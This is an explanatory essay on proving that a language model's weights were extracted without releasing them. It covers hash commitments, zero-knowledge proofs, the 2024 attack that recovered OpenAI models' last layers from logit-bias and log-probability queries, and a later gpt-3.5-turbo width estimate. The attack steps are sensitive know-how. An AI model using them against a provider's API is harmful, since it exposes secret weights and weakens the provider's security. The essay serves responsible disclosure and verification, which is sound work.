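# Proving that an AI model's weights were extracted without releasing them

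## What has to be proved, and the tools for proving it

Model extraction is the recovery of a machine-learning model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, by someone the owner never gave them to. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic spend heavily to train large language models, keep the weights secret and sell access to the models' answers. If an outsider recovers some of those weights, the company and its customers would want to know, but the outsider has to convince them that the recovery happened.

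The most obvious way to prove that a model's weights were extracted is to publish them, since anyone could then run the recovered model beside the original and compare. But publication does the harm that a responsible researcher wants to avoid. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) quotes two reasons OpenAI has given for its secrecy, competition and safety, and publishing the weights would undermine both. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, adds that extraction is often a step toward other attacks, because people who know a model's weights can attack it more effectively. Publication also can't be undone. Announcing the result without the weights would avoid these harms, but someone who had recovered no weights could make the same announcement, so outsiders need other evidence.

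### Weights, queries and copies

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to each token that might come next. Its architecture is the plan of the computation, and its weights are the numbers used in that computation. A developer can release the weights for anyone to download, as the research group EleutherAI did with its Pythia models. Or it can keep the model on its own servers and offer access through an API, an interface that lets a customer's program send text and get an answer. Here, the provider is a company that offers a model only through an API, and the claimant is the person who says they have recovered that model's weights.

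Carlini and colleagues write the last step of a language model as

$$f_\theta(p) = \mathrm{softmax}(\mathbf{W} \cdot g_\theta(p)).$$

Here $p$ is the prompt and $g_\theta(p)$ is everything the model computes before its last layer, a vector whose length $h$ is called the hidden dimension, or width. The matrix $\mathbf{W}$ turns this vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The vocabulary is much larger than the width. For example, models in the LLaMA family have widths between 4,096 and 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. This difference in size leaves detectable structure in the model's outputs, which the team used to extract the last layer of two OpenAI models in 2024. OpenAI confirmed the result in private.

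NIST defines extraction as an attack in which someone queries a model and infers its architecture and parameters from the outputs. It also lists side channels, which are physical traces of the computation such as electromagnetic emissions. Researchers have recovered simple networks from these traces. Copying the weight file from the provider's server, as a thief or disloyal employee might, is different because it yields the exact weights, whereas a claimant who works from the model's outputs gets an approximation.

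Even a perfect query attack cannot determine every weight. For example, a toy model that multiplies its input by 3 and then by 2 gives the same outputs as one that multiplies by 6 and then by 1, so no query can tell them apart. A change to the weights that leaves every output the same is called a symmetry, and large models have many. In the formula above, multiplying $\mathbf{W}$ by any invertible $h \times h$ matrix $\mathbf{G}$ and undoing the change in the vector that feeds it leaves the logits the same. Carlini and colleagues therefore recover $\mathbf{W} \cdot \mathbf{G}$ for some unknown $\mathbf{G}$, and they prove that for the usual kind of transformer (the architecture behind today's language models) nobody can recover $\mathbf{W}$ exactly from the logits. A fair comparison first applies the allowed symmetry that brings the two sets of weights closest together, then measures the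 remaining difference, called the aligned distance, which is zero for the two toy models.

Here, "extraction" means only the recovery of a model's weights or internal dimensions. Most current news about "extracting" AI models instead concerns distillation, which is training a new model to imitate another's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes distillation as a legitimate and common technique, which laboratories use on their own models to make smaller and cheaper ones. But it accuses three other laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude in order to "extract" Claude's capabilities. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) uses the same wording. The imitating model has its own weights, perhaps in a different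 number and arrangement, and there may be no sensible way to match them with the original's. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) uses "extraction" for both, but separates attempts to replicate what a model can do from attempts to recover its parameters.

A claimant cannot prove that weights were extracted just by showing that their model and the provider's answer a thousand questions in much the same way, because a good distillation would also produce that similarity.

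### Five claims inside one

"We extracted the model" is at least five claims, and evidence for one of them can leave the others untouched.

1. The claimant holds some data. Showing a file to somebody would settle this, and so would some of the cryptography below. By itself it is worth very little, because everyone holds some data.
2. The data match the provider's weights. This calls for a comparison with something on the provider's side: the weights, a fingerprint of them, or at the least the model's answers.
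3. They match to a stated closeness. For a copied file the closeness can be perfect. For extracted weights the claimant has to give a measure of distance, a threshold, and the symmetries that the comparison allows.
4. The claimant held them by a certain date. If the weights leak next month, anyone will be able to produce them, and only a dated record will separate the claimant from people who downloaded the leak.
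5. The claimant got them by a certain route, such as queries to the public API, a side channel, a break-in or a friend on the staff.

For security, the most important of these is often how the weights were obtained. If ordinary queries are enough to recover them, every provider with a similar API has a problem, whereas an employee stealing a disk is a problem for only one provider. A proof of possession doesn't show which of these happened, because any program that generates the proof from weights recovered through queries would generate an equally valid one from the same weights on a stolen disk.

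Weights extracted by queries typically contain small errors. A file identical to the provider's in every bit is strong evidence against extraction by queries, since the answers do not contain enough information to determine every bit. But an approximate match is not evidence of extraction, because an employee who stole the file could apply a random symmetry to it and add a little noise, and the result would look just like extracted weights.

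Evidence about the route has to come from somewhere else, such as the provider's logs of the claimant's queries, or a published method that other people repeat on a model whose weights they already hold. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, a post of September 2026, reports that the operators had not broken encryption or compromised a database, and had worked by manipulating their interactions with the models. This is a claim about the route from the party that runs the servers. A claimant could also try to include the route in the statement they prove, for example "I hold a record of answers, signed by the provider, from which this algorithm computes these weights". This would show that the answers were enough to recover the weights, which is most of what a security reader wants to know, but it would require a provider that signs its answers.

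### Commitments

Nearly every proposal for proving such claims without publication uses the same two cryptographic tools. The simpler is the commitment, which works like a message sealed in an envelope and left on a table. The writer can no longer change the message, a property cryptographers call binding, and nobody else can read it until the writer opens the envelope, which they call hiding.

The usual construction uses a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a 256-bit string called its hash. Changing a single bit gives an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. Publishing a file's hash therefore binds the publisher to the file. The University of Tartu's *Commitment Schemes* (2010), a set of lecture slides, describes a server that stores its data with clients it does not trust. The server keeps only the hash, and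 when the clients return the data, it hashes them again and compares the two hashes.

A plain hash does not reliably hide the message, though. Suppose a claimant works out that a secret model has a width of 2,048 and publishes the hash of that number. Anyone can find the width in a moment by hashing every number up to 100,000. To prevent this, the claimant picks a long random string $r$, called a salt, and publishes $H(m \,\|\, r)$, the hash of the message $m$ joined to $r$, while keeping $m$ and $r$ secret. A reader who does not know $r$ then cannot check guesses at $m$. To open the commitment, the claimant reveals $m$ and $r$, and everyone can recompute the hash.

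No outsider could guess the contents of a whole weight file from its hash, even without a salt. But the provider has its own file to compare, so if the claimant holds an exact copy, the provider can immediately check that the plain hashes match. This is an easy test for copied files, but it is useless for extracted weights, because a rounding difference in one weight out of billions gives a completely different hash. Much of the difficulty in proving extraction arises because hashes can show that two files are identical but not that they are close.

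A commitment cannot be both absolutely hiding and absolutely binding, according to a short note by the Weizmann Institute of Science. If the published value fits only one message, someone with unlimited computing power can try all messages until one fits, so the message stays hidden only because that search is too hard in practice. If the value fits many messages, a sender with unlimited computing power could find a second one and switch to it, so binding also depends on a search being too hard. This is not a great worry in practice, but every commitment relies on an assumption about what nobody can compute.

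A Merkle tree is a commitment to a large file that its owner can open in part. If the file has four blocks, the owner hashes each one to get $h_1, h_2, h_3, h_4$. The owner then hashes the first two together to get $h_{12}$ and the last two to get $h_{34}$, hashes those two together to get the root, and publishes only the root. To show later that the third block was in the file, the owner reveals that block along with $h_4$ and $h_{12}$. The reader hashes the block, combines the result with $h_4$, combines that with $h_{12}$, and checks that this gives the published root. For a file of about a million blocks, the owner has to reveal only 20 hashes for each block opened. If somebody might guess the contents of a block, each block needs its own salt. The number of hashes revealed also shows roughly how many blocks there are, which hints at the size of a secret model.

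### Zero-knowledge proofs

Opening all or part of a commitment reveals the data in that part. A zero-knowledge proof lets a prover convince a verifier that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. ZKProof (2022), the reference document of a community effort to standardise the technique, defines the statement using an instance, which both sides know; a witness, which only the prover has to know; and a relation that determines which witnesses fit which instances. The statement is that the instance has a fitting witness, or that the prover knows one.

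A buyer can prove in this way that they are an adult. The instance is an identity chip, the witness is the birthdate with a certifying authority's signature on it, and the seller learns only that the buyer is old enough. The proof depends on that signature. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri, 2025) introduces the idea with a citizen who proves that their income is below $30,000 without disclosing it. Taken literally, this shows only that the citizen knows a number smaller than 30,000, which anyone does. The proof is useful only if something ties the hidden number to the citizen's real income, such as a tax office's signature or an earlier commitment. *Commit-and-Prove Zero-Knowledge Proof Systems*, a standardisation proposal, notes that most applications need a commitment for the hidden data. A claimant likewise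 has to tie the hidden weights to the model in question, because anyone with a computer can truthfully say they know some numbers that work as weights.

A proof system needs three properties. It is complete if an honest prover with a true statement succeeds, and sound if a cheating prover with a false one fails, except with negligible probability. It is zero-knowledge if the verifier learns only that the statement is true. That the last two can hold together is surprising, and a classical example with small numbers shows how. Let all multiplication be modulo 23, so that only remainders after division by 23 count. The powers of 2 then repeat after 11 steps. The prover has a secret exponent $w = 7$ and has published $x = 2^7 = 13$. To prove knowledge of $w$:

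1. The prover picks a random number, say $k = 4$, and sends $a = 2^4 = 16$.
2. The verifier picks a random challenge between 0 and 10, say $c = 3$.
3. The prover answers with $s = k + cw = 25$, which is 3 modulo 11.
4. The verifier checks that $2^s = a \cdot x^c$. Both sides come to 8.

A prover who does not know $w$ can prepare for only one challenge, and so has a one in 11 chance of passing. A prover who could answer two different challenges $c$ and $c'$ after the same first message could use the answers $s$ and $s'$ to compute $w = (s - s')/(c - c')$ modulo 11, so being able to answer both amounts to knowing the secret. The verifier learns nothing about $w$, because anyone can make a record that looks just like a real one by choosing $c$ and $s$ first and then computing an $a$ that passes the check. A reader can find $w$ by trial with numbers this small, but no ordinary computer could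 do so with the 4,096-bit modulus that ZKProof suggests.

This is a proof of knowledge, which is stricter than a proof that a witness exists. Only a proof of knowledge is useful for stolen weights, because the provider already has the weights and so nobody disputes that they exist. The claimant must show that they also have the weights.

Anyone can invent a record of the exchange above, so the record convinces only the verifier who chose the challenge. The standard way to convince the public is the Fiat–Shamir heuristic, which replaces the verifier's challenge with a hash of the messages so far. The prover cannot control this hash, and the result is a single file that anyone can verify. Some other systems for public proofs need a setup step that produces shared parameters, and readers have to trust whoever ran it.

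Researchers already apply such proofs to AI models. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical arrangement in which the provider is the prover and the weights are the witness. The customer's input and the model's output are public, and the proof shows that the output came from the model. Checking the proof usually takes much less computation than producing it. In an extraction case, the claimant instead wants to prove something about the provider's model. A proof that two sets of weights are close would need both sets as witness, and the claimant has only one.

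Working alone, the claimant can still publish a salted hash of the recovered file, with a zero-knowledge proof that they know a file of the right size and format that produces the hash. If readers trust the publication date, this establishes that some data existed by then, but the data could be random numbers, a distilled imitation, or the weights of Pythia, which anyone can download. The method is even weaker for small facts such as a model's width, because a claimant who does not know the width can commit to fifty different guesses under fifty names and later open the one that turns out to be right. The commitment becomes evidence about the provider's model only when a later step compares its contents with something the claimant did not choose.

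### Four questions for each case

Checking a claim of extraction requires a reference from the provider to compare with the claimant's data. The best reference is the provider's weight file, but only the provider has it. A commitment that the provider published earlier can stand in for the file if there is reason to believe that the committed weights are those of the model behind the API. Anyone can use the API's answers as a reference, but they determine the weights only up to symmetry, and a good imitation can produce many of the same answers.

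A proof of extraction needs a criterion of closeness. "Nearly identical" could mean a small distance between the weights after alignment, or functional equivalence, where the models give the same outputs within a tolerance on all or nearly all inputs. A threshold also needs a scale. An error of 0.01 per weight is small if typical weights are near 1, but as large as the weights themselves if they are near 0.01.

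A proof may require trusting the provider, who can have reasons to deny a true claim or confirm a vague one. It may instead require trusting an auditor who sees both files, the people who ran a setup step, or only the assumption that nobody can break a particular hash function.

A proof can keep every weight hidden and still disclose the model's size or width. Even a yes-or-no answer leaks information when the claimant can ask again, because a provider that tells a claimant whether each of a series of candidate sets of weights is close enough is helping them find the real weights.

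## OpenAI's private confirmation of an extracted layer, 2024

In March 2024, Carlini and colleagues announced that they had extracted the last layers of two OpenAI models and that OpenAI had confirmed the extraction. They published the method and the size of the remaining error, but not the weights. More than half of the team worked at Google DeepMind, and the rest at ETH Zurich, the University of Washington, McGill University and OpenAI.

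The team had known of the method since 2020 but saw no interesting use for it until October 2023, when they realised it would work on the APIs of production models. Earlier attacks mostly rebuilt a network from its input layer upwards, and succeeded only on small ones. This one starts at the output and stops after a single layer, because everything before that layer is nonlinear and the team saw no obvious way to continue. The last layer holds only about 103 million of the 1.4 billion weights (7%) in Pythia-1.4B, an open model with the same width as one of the two OpenAI models. OpenAI confirmed the extraction of this layer only, and nobody in this case claimed to hold a whole model.

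### From answers to a layer

Suppose that a toy model has a vocabulary of three tokens, a width of two, and this last layer:

$$\mathbf{W} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

If the hidden vector for some prompt is (1, 2), the logits are (1, 2, 3). If it is (4, 1), they are (4, 1, 5). The third logit always equals the sum of the first two, so every logit vector lies in the same plane within three-dimensional space. An observer who sees only the logits can notice the plane and conclude that the width is two. The observer can also write two logit vectors side by side as a matrix:

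$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 4 \\ 2 & 1 \\ 3 & 5 \end{pmatrix} = \mathbf{W} \cdot \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 4 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix on the left is $\mathbf{W}$ multiplied by $\mathbf{G}$, whose columns are the hidden vectors that the observer never saw. Anyone who has collected enough logit vectors therefore already has the last layer, up to $\mathbf{G}$.

Carlini and colleagues send a real model $n$ random prompts, where $n$ is larger than the model's width $h$, and collect the logit vectors in a matrix $\mathbf{Q}$. This matrix equals $\mathbf{W} \cdot \mathbf{H}$, where $\mathbf{H}$ holds the hidden vectors, so at most $h$ of the logit vectors are linearly independent. The number is exactly $h$ unless the hidden vectors or the columns of $\mathbf{W}$ span fewer than $h$ dimensions, which is very unlikely.

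The team counts the directions using the singular values of $\mathbf{Q}$, which measure how far the logit vectors spread along each of a set of perpendicular directions. In exact arithmetic, $h$ singular values would be above zero and the rest would be zero. Computer rounding turns the zeros into tiny values, so the team sorts the singular values and looks for where they fall by the largest factor. For Pythia-1.4B, whose width is 2,048, no such drop appears with fewer than 2,048 prompts. With more prompts, the number of large singular values stops growing at 2,048. The same calculation, called a singular value decomposition, writes $\mathbf{Q}$ as $\mathbf{U} \cdot \mathbf{\Sigma} \cdot \mathbf{V}^\top$, and the product $\mathbf{U} \cdot \mathbf{\Sigma}$ is the last layer up to $\mathbf{G}$.

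No production API returned logits. OpenAI's API did return the log probabilities of the five most likely tokens, and it let customers steer the model's wording by adding a bias to the logits of tokens they chose. The team combined these two features over many queries to work out every logit, up to a constant added to all of them that does not change the softmax function's output.

### Results on open and secret models

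The team first tried the method on six models with public weights, two sizes each of GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA. For five of them, the width it found was off by at most one. The aligned error of the recovered layer was $4 \cdot 10^{-4}$ and $6 \cdot 10^{-4}$ for the two GPT-2 models, and between $3 \cdot 10^{-5}$ and $8 \cdot 10^{-5}$ for the other four. Storing LLaMA 7B's weights at lower precision, as companies often do to save memory, did not change the width the method found.

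The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has a documented width of 768, while the attack gave 757. When the team collected the model's hidden vectors for 10,000 queries, it found only 757 distinct directions at the default precision. At higher precision all 768 appeared, but a dozen or so were much weaker than the rest. So the attack had correctly measured how the model behaves, even though its result differed from the specification. A provider asked to confirm or deny that "the width is 757" could honestly have denied it, although the attack had worked. A claimant and a provider therefore have to agree beforehand whether "width" means the documented width or the number of directions the model uses in practice.

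The team then attacked five OpenAI models. In the table, "Not run" marks extractions that the team chose not to perform, along with its estimate of what they would have cost.

| OpenAI model | Width found | Cost of the width | Aligned error of the last layer | Cost of the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $5 \cdot 10^{-4}$ | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $7 \cdot 10^{-4}$ | $12 |
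| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | not run | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | not run | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | not run | $8,000 (estimate) |

Extracting the layer took up to 20 million queries for ada and up to 40 million for babbage, though the bills were small. Cost was hardly the obstacle for the other three models, where the team said it stopped at the width to preserve the security of the weights. The paper states in one sentence that both attacks, on the width and on the whole layer, worked for all five models. The results table contradicts that sentence and is more specific, so only ada and babbage count as confirmed extractions of weights.

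A correct width is fairly weak evidence by itself, because a lucky or well-informed guess could have produced the first column of the table. Developers like round numbers, 1,024 and 2,048 are both powers of two, and other researchers had already tried to infer model sizes from benchmark scores. If closeness is measured fairly, a close match to tens of millions of weights is stronger evidence, because nobody could have guessed them.

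### Closeness when a million numbers are free

To measure how close the extracted matrix $\tilde{\mathbf{W}}$ was to the real matrix $\mathbf{W}$, the team first used least squares to find the $h \times h$ matrix $\mathbf{G}$ that makes $\tilde{\mathbf{W}} \cdot \mathbf{G}$ as close as possible to $\mathbf{W}$. It then took the root mean square (RMS) of the remaining differences, a kind of average difference per weight.

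For ada, $\mathbf{G}$ contains 1,024 × 1,024 numbers, a little over a million. Tuning that many numbers before the measurement could make any guess fit if the layer had few enough weights to match, and the number of weights depends on the size of the vocabulary. AI SDK's *OpenAI Provider*, a page of developer documentation, lists 50256 as a token number in the GPT tokenizer. Tokens are numbered from zero, so the vocabulary has at least 50,257 of them, and ada's last layer has about 51.5 million weights.

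Least squares treats each column of $\mathbf{W}$ separately. A column is a list of 50,257 numbers, and the procedure tries to build it by adding up the claimant's 1,024 columns in the best proportions. If the claimant's columns are random, they span a random 1,024-dimensional slice of a 50,257-dimensional space. On average, such a slice captures only 1,024/50,257 of the squared length of the real column, about 2%. The share of the error that remains is

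$$\sqrt{1 - \frac{1024}{50257}} \approx 0.99.$$

A claimant who submitted a matrix of zeros would get an error equal to the typical size of the real weights. Random numbers, with the best possible alignment, would get an error 99% as large, because the alignment tunes only a million numbers and 51.5 million have to match. The exact vocabulary size matters little, since with half as many tokens the figure would still be 98%.

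The test is weaker for models whose width is closer to their vocabulary size. LLaMA 65B has a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000, so aligning a random matrix would leave only 86% of the error. If the two numbers were equal, any invertible matrix would align perfectly and the test would be worthless. Anyone who reuses the test should calculate a random matrix's score and report it beside the result.

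Carlini and colleagues give the RMS difference between a randomly initialised model and the actual weights as $2 \cdot 10^{-2}$. Ada's error is 40 times smaller than this, and babbage's is 29 times smaller. They report that the error is 100 to 500 times smaller than that of random weights for the open models, which is roughly right for Pythia and LLaMA but too high for GPT-2, where the ratios are 50 and 33.

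The typical size of ada's weights is unpublished, so an outside reader has to estimate it from open models. If the team took its baseline before alignment, the figure also includes the size of the random weights, and a fair baseline would be lower. These gaps don't matter much. If ada's weights are typically about $2 \cdot 10^{-2}$, the extracted columns account for more than 99.9% of the squared length of the real ones. If the weights are five times smaller, the share is still 98%, compared with 2% for random columns.

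The paper's introduction describes the result as a "mean squared error of $10^{-4}$". That would mean an RMS error of $10^{-2}$, which is half the random baseline and a rather poor match. The results table and the text around it both give an RMS error below $7 \cdot 10^{-4}$, so the introduction is almost certainly mistaken. But a reader without access to either matrix can only rely on the published number, and the two versions differ by a factor of 14 or more.

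Because the comparison allows any $\mathbf{G}$, it treats two matrices as identical whenever their columns span the same space. OpenAI therefore confirmed only a 1,024-dimensional space inside a 50,257-dimensional one for ada. Specifying that space takes about 50.4 million numbers, and the matrix's other million or so stayed unknown. The team showed that more is recoverable in principle. Nearly all language models rescale the hidden vector to a fixed length before the last layer, so the hidden vectors lie on a sphere and the logits lie on a stretched sphere, an ellipsoid. Finding the ellipsoid leaves only a rotation unknown and roughly halves the number of missing values. The team got this to work on Pythia-14M, a very small model, but judged that it would take too much computation for large ones.

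Low-precision storage could remove even the unknown rotation. If a provider stores each weight in 4 or 8 bits, only one of the infinitely many candidates $\mathbf{W} \cdot \mathbf{G}$ will contain only values that format can represent. Finding it is hard in general, though perhaps not in every case. If somebody found it, an extracted layer could match the provider's file almost bit for bit, and an exact match would no longer be good evidence that the file was stolen.

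### How the confirmation worked

The team built a proof of concept in November 2023. In December it notified every service it knew to be vulnerable, and several others in case a variant of the attack worked on them. OpenAI gave permission before the team extracted the last layer of any OpenAI model. No other provider gave advance permission for its production models, so all five models in the table are OpenAI's, although the attack also applied to Google's PaLM-2.

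To check the widths, the team only had to name each number and have OpenAI say whether it was right. All five were exactly right. Checking the layers of ada and babbage required one party to have both the extracted and the true matrix, because the two had to be aligned. Carlini and colleagues report the resulting errors but do not record who ran the calculation. The natural arrangement is for the claimant to send the extracted matrix to the provider, which learns nothing new about its own model and can send back a single number. If the provider sent its matrix to the claimant instead, it would give away the remaining secret, including $\mathbf{G}$.

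OpenAI asked the team not to publish the widths of the two gpt-3.5-turbo models. Width often correlates with the total number of parameters, so publishing it would have given competitors an estimate of the models' size. The team did publish the widths of ada, babbage and babbage-002, because it considered these models deprecated and the disclosure harmless. This was true enough of ada and babbage, which OpenAI had announced would be unavailable from 4 January 2024, but babbage-002 was the replacement for both and remained open to customers for more than two years afterwards.

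After the comparison, the team deleted all data associated with the attack, which protected the weights better than a promise to keep them safe. The team later devised a way to tell whether a model uses LayerNorm or RMSNorm, two common normalisation methods. LayerNorm subtracts the average from the hidden vector, which removes one dimension, while RMSNorm does not, and a small change to the attack reveals the missing dimension. The team found that ada and babbage use LayerNorm, as expected of models descended from GPT-2, but it could not test the GPT-3.5 models because it had already deleted their data.

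Deleting the extracted matrix also rules out any later audit. Publishing a salted hash before the deletion would not have solved this, since nobody can open a commitment to a file that no longer exists. OpenAI could have kept a copy of the extracted matrix without adding risk, because it already holds the original. With a published hash of that copy, an auditor could have repeated the alignment on the same two matrices years later.

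Before the paper was published, Google and OpenAI made the attack harder by limiting customers' ability to use the logit bias and log probabilities together. Google changed its API after the standard 90-day disclosure period, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. According to the team, the changes made the attack considerably more expensive but not impossible. The team also sent advance copies of the paper to everyone the attack might affect. The paper appeared later in March and, after specialists had reviewed the method, at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July.

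### What outsiders could check

Outsiders could check the method completely. The mathematics is short, and anyone with a suitable computer can run the attack on GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA, whose weights are public, and calculate the aligned error. Such a test shows that a typical language model's last layer can be recovered from its logits. The errors for ada and babbage are also about as large as expected, since they are close to those for GPT-2, and OpenAI's GPT-3 models use almost the same design.

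OpenAI's customers noticed the change to its API. In *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user complained that code that had worked a month earlier no longer did. The bias still influenced which tokens the model chose, but since 3 March it had stopped altering the reported log probabilities. In *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, another user dated the same change to about 4 March and noticed that the API now returned the 20 most likely tokens instead of five. These complaints are useful evidence because the users had no stake in the paper. OpenAI broke its customers' programs to block one combination of features, which it would hardly have done if the attack did not work.

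Outsiders could not repeat the central result when the paper came out, because ada and babbage had become unavailable two months earlier and the cheap version of the attack had stopped working a few days or weeks earlier. In principle, an outsider could still have measured the width of babbage-002 with a more expensive method. But when Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) needed that width for *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, they took 1,536 from the 2024 paper and described it as confirmed.

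Readers therefore had to trust that the errors for ada and babbage were as small as reported, that OpenAI used the real weights in the comparison, and that the team deleted its data. They had to take even more on trust for the GPT-3.5 models. OpenAI confirmed the width that the team had found, but readers did not learn the number, so they had no figure to test.

Eric Wallace, one of the paper's authors, worked at OpenAI. The paper is therefore not an independent assessment of the company, and a skeptic could say that OpenAI helped to assess itself. But his authorship also makes it hard to believe that the team invented or exaggerated the confirmation, because OpenAI could have contradicted a false report at once.

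The interests of the two sides also made the arrangement credible. OpenAI had little to gain from saying publicly that outsiders had taken part of its models for a few dollars, especially when most of them worked for a competitor. A false denial would also have been risky, because the team had its own evidence in the sharp drop of the singular values and could have published the method for others to try while the models were still available. Researchers led by Matthew Finlayson found the same weakness independently at about the same time, so OpenAI could not have kept it quiet for long. None of this would reassure a reader who suspected collusion, but it is difficult to see what either side would have gained from colluding over two obsolete models.

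The case also establishes how the claimants got the weights, which a proof of possession normally does not. OpenAI had approved the attack in advance and its servers answered the millions of queries, so the company could tell that the weights came from the API and not from a stolen disk. Readers can see from the open models that queries are enough to extract the weights. A claimant who approached a provider only after finishing an extraction would find it harder to show where the weights came from, because the provider would have to search its logs for an attack it hadn't known about.

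### Since 2024

Nobody appears to have published another recovery of weights from a production language model. The closest successor is a 2025 paper by Finlayson and colleagues, who tried to reduce what remains unknown in the last layer by finding the ellipsoid. They succeeded on a model with a million parameters and a width of 64. The number of answers needed grows with the square of the width, and the cost grows slightly faster than its cube. At OpenAI's prices in September 2025, they estimated a cost of about $1,000 for babbage-002 and $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo, though the second figure relies on an estimate of the model's width. For a model with 70 billion parameters, at the price of GPT-4 Turbo, they estimated over $16 million.

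Computing time would be an even greater obstacle. The time to fit the ellipsoid grows with the sixth power of the width, so doubling the width multiplies the work by 64. Extrapolating from small cases, Finlayson and colleagues estimate that a 70-billion-parameter model would take thousands of years, though they offer this figure only for intuition. They leave open whether a faster algorithm exists. Unless somebody finds one, a claimant who has extracted a large model's last layer will know it only up to an arbitrary $\mathbf{G}$, and any proof of the match must include the alignment step.

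Most research described as extraction now studies distillation. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares six attacks in which the attacker receives only text, without token probabilities, and none of them recovers any parameters.

The features that the 2024 attack relied on are still available on some models. OpenAI's 2026 API reference, *Create chat completion*, describes a logit bias and log probabilities for up to 20 tokens, but warns that support depends on the model, particularly for newer reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. As of December 2026, OpenAI's help pages offer the bias only on "supported Chat Completions models". In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users quote an error message rejecting requests for log probabilities from reasoning models. They could get some log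 probabilities from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off, but requests for more than one alternative token often failed.

Google first tightened its API, then loosened it and apparently tightened it again. In July 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced log probabilities for Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform. That October, Finlayson and colleagues wrote that OpenAI was the only major commercial provider to offer them, apparently overlooking Google. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a user reports that requests for log probabilities from two newer Gemini 3-series models had worked until that day, but then returned an error that the models did not support them. J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, found that the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them. Anthropic's API did not offer a logit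 bias in 2024, and the attack never worked against it.

OpenAI has since shut down the other three models from the 2024 experiment, as it did ada and babbage. A post in the forum thread *Deprecation notice* gives 28 September 2026 as the closing date for babbage-002 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, and OpenAI's API reference gives the same date for gpt-3.5-turbo-1106. By November, none of the three appeared on OpenAI's list of models still due to close. Outsiders can no longer query any of these models to test the confirmed widths, and only OpenAI could repeat the comparison with the real weights.

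## Claims made without the provider: a published width and a leaked model

In early 2024, two other claims about secret models became public without the owners' help. Researchers estimated the width of OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo from its API, which gave readers a single number and no way to inspect the model. An anonymous user also posted the weights of a model called miqu, which many people took for a secret model of the French company Mistral. People who downloaded it had all the weights, but for about three days they could not establish where the model came from.

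### An estimate of gpt-3.5-turbo's width

In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) used the same weakness as Carlini and colleagues, having found it independently. They call the space that contains all of a model's logits the model's image. The image's dimension equals the model's width, and Carlini and colleagues describe the same space as the last layer up to an unknown $\mathbf{G}$.

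To measure the image, they too used the logit bias to work out the probability of every token from answers that listed only five. A bias of $\beta$ on one token multiplies its probability, relative to any token without a bias, by $e^\beta$. Let $p_v$ be the normal probability of the most likely token, and let $p'_v$ and $p'_i$ be the probabilities of that token and of a rare token $i$ after the rare one has received the bias. The rare token's normal probability is then

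$$p_i = p_v \cdot \frac{p'_i}{p'_v} \cdot e^{-\beta}.$$

Suppose the most likely token normally has a probability of 0.5, and adding a bias of 10 to the rare token raises its probability to 0.2 and lowers the most likely token's to 0.4. The bias multiplies the ratio of the rare token's probability to the most likely token's by about 22,000, so the rare token's normal probability is 0.5 × (0.2/0.4) / 22,000, or about one in 88,000.

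OpenAI's API also gave slightly different answers to the same query, perhaps because copies of the model ran on different hardware. Mixing numbers from two copies would have spoiled the result, so the team applied no bias to the two most likely tokens in any query. Biasing other tokens does not change the difference between these two tokens' log probabilities, so the team could use that difference to tell which copy had answered. This left three of the five places in each answer for new tokens. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and four copies, the team calculated that one complete output would take about 133,000 queries. It put the cost of its findings on gpt-3.5-turbo at under $1,000.

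Between 1 and 19 February 2024, the team collected nearly 6,000 outputs from gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, the January version of gpt-3.5-turbo. The singular values of these outputs dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. In earlier tests on Pythia models with widths from 512 to 1,024, the drop occurred exactly at the documented width. The abstract nevertheless gives gpt-3.5-turbo's width as about 4,096.

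Finlayson and colleagues chose the lower number because developers traditionally use powers of two, and 4,096 is $2^{12}$. They add that errors in the data can only make the width look larger. If 504 of the outputs were corrupt, a model with a width of 4,096 would appear to have a width of 4,600. But that would be about one output in twelve, and the main reason to suspect so many errors is that 4,096 is a power of two.

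This is not an especially strong reason. LLaMA models have widths of 5,120 and 6,656 as well as 4,096 and 8,192, and OpenAI's babbage-002 has a width of 1,536. The widths 1,536, 5,120 and 6,656 are multiples of 512 but not powers of two. Another multiple of 512, 4,608, lies inside the measured range and requires few or no corrupt outputs. The measurement is good evidence that the width was no more than about 4,650, but 4,096 is an informed guess. The team also guessed that the model used about 7 billion parameters for each token, as most known models of that width do, and this figure is no more certain than the width.

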